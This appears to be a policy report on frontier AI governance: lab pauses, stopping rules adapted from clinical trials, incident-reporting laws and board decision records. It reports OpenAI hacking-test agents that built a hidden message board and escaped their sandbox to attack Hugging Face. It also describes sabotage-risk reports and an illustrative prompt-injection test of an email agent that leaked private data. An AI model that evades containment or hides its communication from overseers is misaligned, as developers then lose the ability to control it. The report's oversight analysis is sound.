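Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Time also reported that the new policy still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company can fairly easily convince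 itself that one of those conditions is not met.

The argument about competition was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage. In June 2026 the company proposed a coordinated slowdown instead. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said the leading labs would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. In August, days before OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and maintained that it had no need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*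 described the result as a split between the two companies.

Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its stock market listing, chief executive Dario Amodei announced three steps. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It would also hold back general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

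Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and better protection against theft than it had at the time. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make models more capable to other projects, including alignment. Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause therefore has a review date and a rough condition for ending, though that condition is the executives' own satisfaction. Amodei used "we" for whoever made the decision and mentioned no vote by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

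A company that rejected unilateral pauses in February could begin one in November partly because this pause is short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and favors slowing down enough to proceed safely. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a lead of a few months can pause for six weeks without falling behind, but not for a year, so the competitive argument against long pauses still stands.

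### How much did the delay slow things down?

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days (Lifland, 2026). It adds that its model probably understates this effect a little. The effect is small because Anthropic stopped only one stage of one model's development and continued the rest of its research.

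The 14-day wait can slow a company more than a dramatic one-time pause, because it applies again to each new model. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place for as long as AI is speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. The group expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are very uncertain, but they can help committee designers compare a repeated wait with a one-time pause.

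The estimates measure only delay, which was not Anthropic's stated purpose. If the company uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the pause may be worth far more than two or three days. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is doing so. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to embed, who have access much like an employee's, could settle that question if they are free to publish the answer.

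Amodei also wants the government to be able to block launches and training runs through a "well-defined administrative process" that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Anthropic's own pause had no such process, and the company's executives chose when it began and will choose when it ends.

### Stopping rules from clinical trials

After a launch, evidence of harm comes in gradually. If a company checks the figures every week, it will eventually see an alarming one by chance, but waiting for certainty would leave people exposed to harm. Medical researchers face the same problem during a trial, so they decide in advance how bad the figures must be at each check to stop the trial.

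Large clinical trials usually have a monitoring board of independent doctors and statisticians. The board reviews the results at planned intervals, while the people running the trial do not see which treatment is doing better. It can recommend stopping the trial, and the sponsor then decides. In 2002 the board of the Women's Health Initiative, an American study of 16,608 women, found that breast cancer among those taking combined hormone therapy had crossed a limit set before the trial began, and that the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The board recommended stopping, and the government agency that funded the trial ended the combined therapy part about three years early.

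#### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

If a drug has no effect, a test at the usual 5% level will still find an apparent effect 5% of the time by chance. With five such tests on separate sets of data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In a trial, each check includes all the earlier data, so the results overlap and the chance is lower. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that it is about 14% for five checks, 19% for ten and 32% for fifty.

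In 1979 O'Brien and Fleming proposed limits that bring the total chance of a false alarm across repeated checks back to 5%. The limits are very strict at first and relax as the data accumulate. Statisticians express them in standard deviations, which measure how much a result usually differs from its expected value by chance. With five equally spaced checks, the limit at check number *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), or 4.56 standard deviations at the first check, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. The last limit is only slightly stricter than the 1.96 used for a single test at the 5% level.

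#### Weekly harm data after a launch

In a hypothetical example, a company releases a new chatbot feature to a test group and counts serious complaints, such as reports that the chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves. Based on a similar group without the feature, it expects 100 complaints a week. If complaints are independent, the standard deviation of the weekly count is roughly the square root of the expected number, so the count will typically vary by about 10.

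The table shows the total excess over the expected number after each week, and the smallest excess that would trigger a pause under three rules. The uncorrected rule always sets the threshold at 1.96 standard deviations. Pocock's 1977 rule always sets it at 2.41, which also keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

| Week | Complaints that week | Total excess so far | Uncorrected limit | Pocock limit | O'Brien-Fleming limit |
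|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 118 | 33 | 28 | 35 | 46 |
| 3 | 112 | 45 | 34 | 42 | 46 |
| 4 | 121 | 66 | 40 | 49 | 46 |
| 5 | 117 | 83 | 44 | 54 | 46 |

The uncorrected rule stops the feature in week 2, Pocock's in week 3 and O'Brien and Fleming's in week 4. The O'Brien-Fleming limit is the same every week because the multiple shrinks as the expected count grows, so 2.04 × √(5/*k*) × √(100*k*) is always about 45.6. A committee could therefore write the whole rule as "The company pauses the feature if total complaints are 46 or more above the expected number at any weekly check."

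The O'Brien-Fleming rule is simple, but it reacts too slowly to harm. If the first week brought 140 complaints, four standard deviations more than expected, the rule would leave the feature running. Strict early limits make sense in a drug trial, because a trial that stops after a few lucky results may never establish whether the drug works. But a company that pauses a chatbot feature by mistake loses a few weeks of its use, so Pocock's limits suit it better. The company could also accept more false alarms, as the Women's Health Initiative did when it allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm about harm and only 2.5% for benefit. The 5% and 14% false-alarm rates given earlier count both increases and decreases in harm, so a company that acts only on increases would have about half as many false alarms.

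The company has to count the right thing. The people who tried the GPT-4o update liked it, so a stopping rule based on user approval would have let it continue. The company also needs a comparison group that keeps the old version, because a news story about chatbots can double complaints about any of them. Such stories also make complaints arrive in bursts, so the complaints aren't independent, as the table assumes, and false alarms are more common than it shows. If the company plans to keep checking after five weeks, it should decide how to spread its allowance of false alarms over the whole period. Lan and DeMets developed a method for this in 1983 that allows unscheduled checks.

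The feature should pause automatically, without a meeting, when complaints cross the limit. The committee should then find out why complaints rose and decide whether to restart the feature. Like monitoring boards, it should also be free to order a pause before complaints reach the limit if they are serious enough.

None of this works well for rare harms. If the company expected one complaint a week, the O'Brien-Fleming rule wouldn't trigger a pause until the total reached about ten in five weeks, double the expected number. For a harm as serious as a death linked to the feature, a single credible case should be enough to start a short pause.

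## What must be reported, how often and to whom?

A committee can't apply a stopping rule unless someone sends it the figures. A company can report when it launches a model, on fixed dates, or after something goes wrong, and a committee that gets only one of these kinds of report will miss a lot.

The attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved no launch, so a committee that received only launch reports would not have heard about it. Quarterly reports might have missed it too. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents had been trading messages on an improvised board since May 12, a little over nine weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. If a problem begins on a random day, the next quarterly report is six or seven weeks away on average, and up to thirteen.

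Incident reports are faster, but staff first have to recognize an incident. An OpenAI team noticed the messages in May but didn't understand them. On June 27 the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. A monthly report listing every unexplained event, whether or not anyone considered it an incident, would have given the committee a chance to ask questions. Launch reports are still necessary because they can reach the committee before the public gets the product.

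### California

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, uses all three kinds of timing. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the act's compute threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

Such a developer must publish a report on any new or substantially modified frontier model before or at launch. The report, which can be a system card, must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons such as biological ones, committing a serious crime or cyberattack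 without human supervision, or escaping control. OpenAI could therefore have launched adult mode without reporting the danger to minors.

Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, unless it tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". It must also review its safety framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. That grace period is a weakness for any committee whose power rests on the framework, because a company could remove the committee's veto, launch the model the committee had objected to, and publish the change three weeks later.

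The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where companies confidentially submit these reports and the internal-use summaries, and where the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public instead gets a yearly summary without company names. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on January 1, 2027.

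Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. The grounds include a missing report, a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and a failure to follow the company's own framework. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was based on the last of these. The act does not give the state power to hold back a launch. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "foundational but limited" and asks whether rules centered on disclosure are adequate for catastrophic risk.

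#### Did California's incident rule cover the Hugging Face attack?

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model each qualify only if someone dies or is injured. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also qualifies, but it must meet the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Finally, an incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception.

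The attack is not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI's duty to report it probably depended on the fourth kind of incident. California could argue that agents using a hidden channel to escape their confinement were deceiving their developer. OpenAI could answer that the agents exploited a flaw without hiding anything, or that a hacking test elicits such behavior. California has the stronger argument on the second point, since the tests were supposed to measure hacking inside a sealed environment. Still, the rule is a poor one, because it leaves room for argument over an event that OpenAI itself called a potential loss-of-control "warning shot".

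The deadline is also uncertain, because the 15 days run from discovery. If OpenAI discovered the incident on June 27, when its responders linked the activity to the tests, the deadline was July 12, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything. If discovery means the day OpenAI realized that its models were behind the attack, it had until at least the end of July. A committee's charter can avoid this problem by counting the days from the first unexplained event.

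### Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

A signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It gets much more information than the public, since the company has to publish at most a summary. A signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

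OpenAI describes its version of this duty in the Frontier Governance Framework. Every six months, it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The second exception may apply often because OpenAI launches models frequently. The new model will get its own report, but people may keep using the old model for a long time without anyone reassessing it.

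A better trigger in the same document depends on the company's reasoning. OpenAI promises to reassess a model and update its report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". More training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident could do that. OpenAI already writes down the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. With that list, a review committee could check each condition every month instead of waiting for executives to notice that one had come true.

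Europe's incident deadlines depend on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face attack fits the cybersecurity category more easily than any category on California's list, though one of the models involved was not on the market.

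The AI Office's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test models itself, and the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's cap for a single violation.

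### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments bring the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk says the largest developers must publish frameworks and follow them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

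New York's law differs from California's in two important ways. It requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and a company that operates in both states will probably work to the shorter deadline. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules. The department could perhaps use that authority to require more detail about how companies approve launches, which would be much quicker than passing another law.

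Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, and the first to require outside audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028. From then on, an independent firm will audit each large developer every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). An auditor checking whether a company followed its own approval procedure would have good reason to ask whether anyone objected to a launch.

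Federal law could still replace these requirements. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Two proposals were pending in Congress in September 2026.

The House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has sponsors from both parties. It went to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A sponsor's statement on Capitol Releases describes published frameworks, independent audits, and incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It adds that the sponsors narrowed the parts that would override state law. The Senate's draft goes further. It would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI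 bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Unless Congress included a similar penalty, that override would end California's fine for companies that break their own published frameworks, and a committee that relied on such a framework would lose its main legal support.

### What the companies promise on their own

OpenAI ties its most detailed documents to launches. The Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report go to the Safety Advisory Group before the chief executive decides. The results then go into the system card and the Model Report, which also serves as the launch report for California.

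OpenAI also promises to assess the Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months, and to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Its older Preparedness Framework includes a similar commitment to a yearly review. The current version of that document dates from April 2025, and Not For Private Gain points out that it does not reflect the company's current structure or the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a launch. OpenAI may have reviewed the document and left it unchanged. But a yearly review should catch this kind of error, because anyone who relied on the document would misunderstand who can stop a launch at OpenAI.

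Anthropic issues its main reports on a schedule. These reports grew out of an October 2025 trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the company's models might act against human intentions in ways that later led to catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

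*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the Risk Report of August 2026 covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for the first from "very low" to "low". Readers can see that change because the company asks the same question about all its models every few months. A gradual rise would be much harder to spot in system cards, which are each written to support the launch of a single model.

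### What an outsider can conclude from a Risk Report

An outside reviewer who sees the full text of a report can judge more than the public can. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic sent METR a revised version on March 3, and METR expected the public text to be updated to match. A review can therefore improve a report, but this one came too late to affect the model's February launch.

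A one-word rating can also fail to show how close the decision was. In the August report, Anthropic noted that its evidence on misalignment could still plausibly support the earlier rating of "very low".

A committee that read only the new rating would not have learned this, or why Anthropic considered the risk low. The reason matters most for the next launch, since a model that is safe mainly because it lacks ability becomes less safe as it improves. If the committee had approved earlier models because they were rated "low", it would need to know that the rating might not apply to a more capable one.

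Redactions are a problem for any system that relies on the public to judge a company's safety. Some are necessary, since a full account of how a monitor fails would help people evade it. SB 53 allows them, but the developer must keep the original for five years and describe, as far as is safe, what kind of material it removed and why. That leaves the company to describe its own omissions. METR used a better method in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, it had left out no redacted information important to its conclusions. Every redacted safety report should include a similar statement from someone outside the company who has read the unredacted version. If the missing material would make a reader more worried, the reviewer should be free to say so.

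### OpenAI's yearly mission report

Under the agreements with California and Delaware, OpenAI's public benefit corporation must publish a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due about a year later. OpenAI had not published one by early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain set out what the report should contain.

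The group wants OpenAI to disclose when and how the Safety and Security Committee has required safeguards or delayed a launch. It also asks what staff and money the committee has, and how the committee learned of the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. These questions are reasonable, because the public knows little about the committee's work. The public learned that the committee had formally asked for delays only through testimony in a lawsuit in May 2026.

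But the agreements require evidence of progress toward the mission, which leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom. The company could fill most of the report with the foundation's grants for medical research and mention the committee in a paragraph. Not For Private Gain predicts that the grants will feature prominently. At one of their regular meetings with OpenAI, the attorneys general could ask for a section on the committee without reopening the agreements.

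### The duties side by side

The fines in the table are maximums.

| Report | When it is due | Who reads it | Public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Everyone | Yes, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| California: launch report | Before or at launch | Everyone | Yes, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
| California: internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No | $1 million per violation |
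| California: critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if urgent | Only in anonymous yearly summaries | $1 million per violation |
| EU: Model Report | By market launch; updates at least every six months, with exceptions | AI Office | A summary at most | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, under the AI Act |
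| EU: serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No | Same as above |
| New York: safety incident, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities | No general duty to publish | $1 million per violation |
| OpenAI: Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Before a covered launch | Safety Advisory Group and chief executive | Partly, through system cards | None in the Preparedness Framework |
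| OpenAI: framework assessment | Every 12 months | Company staff; two boards or committees see material changes | Material changes, within 30 days | California's, if OpenAI breaks its published framework |
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Every three to six months | Directors, trustees and the public | Yes, with redactions | None in the policy |
| OpenAI: mission report | Yearly | Everyone | Yes | No fixed fine; a court could order compliance |

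### What the rules leave out

None of these duties expressly requires a company to disclose that its review committee objected to a launch.

California comes close to requiring companies to disclose a committee's decision in two places. The launch report must cover "other steps" the company took to fulfill its framework, so if the framework required a committee's approval, the company would presumably have to report whether the committee gave it. The ban on false statements would also apply to a company that advertised its committee's support when the committee had objected. Neither rule helps if the framework makes the committee advisory and the company doesn't mention the objection. The European code requires the Model Report to explain why the company accepts the risks and how it decided to go ahead. An honest explanation would probably include a serious internal objection, but the code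 doesn't explicitly require this, and the public might never see the explanation.

In California, employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may also tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The company may not punish them for it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of employees who seem to do this kind of work. Members of the Expert Council would have had no such protection when they opposed adult mode, because they are outsiders and emotional dependence on a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under the act.

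Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is the only duty in SB 53 to give directors safety information on a schedule. It depends on an employee being worried enough to use a whistleblower channel, so it is an unreliable way for a board to learn that its own review committee was overruled.

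Launch reports can also come too late to be useful to a committee. California and Europe both accept a report that arrives on the day of the launch, so a regulator may first read about a model's risks when customers are already using it. A committee needs the same material well before then, but no rule described here sets a deadline for providing it. A company could set one in the committee's charter. For example, the charter could require complete test results at least ten working days before a planned launch, and restart that period if the model changes substantially.

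The missing disclosure would take one line in the launch report, in which the company would state whether the committee had approved the launch, objected to it or not finished its review. If executives went ahead without approval, the company would also state who decided and why. Some committee members might hesitate to object if their objections would become public, and a company might prefer to appoint people who rarely object. If these problems proved serious, the company could send the line to the attorney general or the AI Office within a day and publish it several months later. Even with that delay, California would have learned of the committee's requests for delay at OpenAI long before a witness described them in court.

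## What records should be kept of decisions?

A one-line public statement that a committee objected to a launch would have to summarize the full decision record. The board is usually the record's most important reader, because directors who hear only the chief executive's version of a launch may never learn that the committee split three to two or that the testers ran out of time.

People who investigate a failure also need the record, to see how a decision looked before anyone knew the outcome. After OpenAI's agents crashed an internal server on July 4, 2026, the company patched it and resumed the hacking tests three days later. Not For Private Gain adds that rebuilding the server wiped the agents' improvised message board as a side effect. Some evidence apparently survived, since investigators later put the traffic at more than 70,000 messages and files. If someone had been required to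 write down on July 7 why it was safe to restart, and what nobody had yet checked, they would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing on that server.

Courts and regulators use records to work out who was responsible. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of conference slides, describes a decision that will probably be judged on such evidence. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to notify the authorities, but its leaders only deactivated the account, because the case did not meet an internal standard of a "credible and imminent" threat. The account belonged to the person behind the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and seven lawsuits followed. The courts will want to know who rejected the team's advice and what those people had read beforehand.

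### The directors' duty to monitor risk

Delaware law gives directors a personal reason to keep good records. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about serious problems reaches them. They breach this duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it. Courts treat either failure as disloyalty, which matters because a Delaware company can excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

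Stockholders bring these suits on the company's behalf and rarely win. The claims seemed almost hopeless until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder obtained the company's records and used the gaps in them to build a case. No board committee dealt with food safety, and the board had no schedule for discussing it. The board had heard some favorable news about food safety, but the minutes from before the deaths contained no sign that managers had passed on the warnings they had received.

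Blue Bell's directors pointed to the company's safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, and said managers regularly briefed them on operations. The court replied that this showed only what managers were doing. It called food safety "mission critical" for an ice cream maker and let the case proceed.

The judge in the 2021 Boeing case applied the same reasoning to aircraft. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and did not discuss it regularly. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes the judge's inference that "exculpatory information not reflected in the document production does not exist", meaning that if the directors had discussed safety, the company would have had a document to prove it. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places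 the ruling among several in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster. The suit later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

Both rulings came early, before trial, when a judge has to draw reasonable inferences in the stockholder's favor, so empty minutes do more damage than they might at trial. Even so, many boards would rather settle than explain at trial why the minutes are empty.

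The argument carries over easily to a company whose main product is an AI model. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* supports it with a March 2026 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that harmed a teenage user. According to the slides, once juries treat a design as dangerous, a board can no longer dismiss consumer safety as an ordinary business risk. The slides also cite *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit alleging that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch GPT-4o ahead of a competitor. Blue Bell's board was hurt by the same pattern, in which managers received a warning and set it aside. Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, Delaware's oversight duty has covered officers as well as directors, so a head of safety also has reason to keep proof that they passed a warning up.

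But this duty gives directors little reason to agree with the committee, though it does give them a reason to keep records. The *Marchand* court said it was judging only whether the board had tried to create a monitoring system, not how well the system worked. It cited an earlier stockholder suit against General Motors over a problem that had killed customers. That suit failed because the company had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the stockholders argued only that it should have been better. A board that reads its committee's objection, discusses it for an hour and launches anyway is therefore in a much safer legal position than a board that never heard of the objection.

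The main exception is a decision to break the law. Directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly break the law, even when doing so is profitable. California requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so a record that directors approved a launch they knew the framework forbade would be strong evidence of disloyalty.

### What stockholders can demand to see

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders inspect a company's records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. After the Boeing ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised boards to document their oversight in a form they could produce if a stockholder demanded an inspection. At the time, a stockholder could sometimes get directors' emails as well as formal papers.

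Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The law now lists what counts as a company's books and records. For a dispute about a launch, the useful items are the minutes of the board and its committees, records of any action they took, and the materials they received in connection with those actions. Emails are not on the list, but if a company has no minutes, a court may order it to produce the functional equivalent, which could well be emails. To get any other record, a stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the particular record is essential.

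A board that keeps proper minutes can therefore usually keep its emails private, which gives it a good reason to keep minutes but also to leave out detail. A lawyer might suggest writing only "The board discussed the safety of the planned launch", which proves that the board paid attention and reveals nothing else. A judge should be slower to infer that a discussion never happened when the law no longer requires the company to hand over emails that might mention it.

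Stockholders' access to a review committee's work also depends on where the committee sits. The list of records they can inspect includes those of a committee of the company's own directors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of staff, so its papers are covered only if they go to the board in connection with a board action. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, which has no stockholders, and stockholders in the company below it have no obvious right to the committee's minutes.

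The word "action" could limit which records Anthropic's stockholders can inspect. Executives normally make the decision on a Risk Report and then send it to the directors with the internal feedback. If the directors only read the papers, the company could argue that the board took no action and that the feedback is therefore not among the records stockholders can inspect. A charter can avoid this by requiring the board to vote on every objection from the committee, even if only to let the objection stand. The vote is an action, so the objection becomes part of the material behind it.

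### What the companies record now

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This access is a check because several hundred colleagues are harder to mislead than one board. But the summary doesn't have to include what the chief executive did with the recommendation, or whether any group member disagreed with it.

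The same document requires fuller records of system changes than of an executive's decision to accept the residual risk of a launch. For models at the "High" level, OpenAI requires authorization, testing, approval and comprehensive records for every change to its systems, and more than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's newest rules on records apply to training. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the September 2026 guidelines call for someone from another team to write a "dissent report" on each safety case, looking for flaws in its argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. OpenAI also wants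 to store transcripts of its agents' activity so that nobody can alter them, and to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

The dissent report is the best idea in any of these documents. It assigns someone to disagree, so critics don't have to volunteer, and it requires a written response, so the team cannot just wait for the critic to give up. When OpenAI published the guidelines, it was still implementing them and described them as early practices that it expected to change. It could use the same procedure for launches.

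Much less is public at board level. The Safety and Security Committee's proceedings are confidential, as is the resolution that defines its powers, and the public learned of its two formal requests for delay only from court testimony. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to describe any occasion when directors who serve on both boards faced a conflict between the two boards, and what they decided. Decision records should include this too, because nearly everyone who could overrule the committee sits on both boards.

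Anthropic's policy implicitly creates a paper trail, because directors receive internal feedback along with the executives' decision and can compare the two. The policy in force in 2025 also committed the company to giving staff summaries of its capability and safeguards reports. Anthropic has no committee, so it has no vote to record. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 required a governance body to approve a safety case, which implies at least a document and an approval, but it had no rule on recording votes or dissent.

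### A model record

Suppose a company wants to launch a feature called Courier, which lets a chatbot read a user's email and send replies without asking first. The company's review committee has five members and can issue binding recommendations, which the board can overrule.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question put | May the company launch Courier, version 1.3, to all 8 million paying subscribers on March 15? |
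| Evidence seen | Testers hid malicious instructions in 2,000 incoming emails. Courier obeyed 38 of them (1.9%) and sent private data to a stranger. The limit set in January was 10 (0.5%). |
| Evidence missing | Tests in any language but English, although 30% of subscribers write mainly in another. An outside security firm's report, due March 20. |
| Votes | March 8: four against the launch as proposed, one in favor. Names attached. |
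| Dissent | R. Okafor: "We set the 0.5% limit before Courier had an undo button. Users can now recall a message for 60 seconds, and most would notice." |
| Conditions | Courier may go to 50,000 English-speaking volunteers if it asks before writing to a new address. Full launch requires 10 failures or fewer per 2,000 emails in each of six languages. |
| Override and reasons | March 12: the board voted 5 to 2 to raise the limit to 500,000 volunteers and kept the other conditions. Reason: asking before writing to a new address blocks most of the known attacks. The board also considered a rival's launch on March 9. |
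| Follow-up date | April 12, or the day of the first confirmed leak, if earlier. |
| Action taken | March 15: launched to 480,000 volunteers. April 2: 7 failures in English, 24 in Portuguese. April 12: committee kept the limit in place. |

The question has to be narrow. If the committee had approved "Courier" in general, a product team could have added access to bank accounts in version 1.4 and claimed it had permission.

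After an accident, the list of missing evidence may be the most valuable part of the record. If Courier leaks a Brazilian user's medical records in May, investigators can see that the committee knew in March that nobody had tested it in Portuguese. They can ask why the company took until April to run that test, which is a better question than whether the committee should have guessed there was a problem. The entry also protects the members by showing that they did not overlook the gap.

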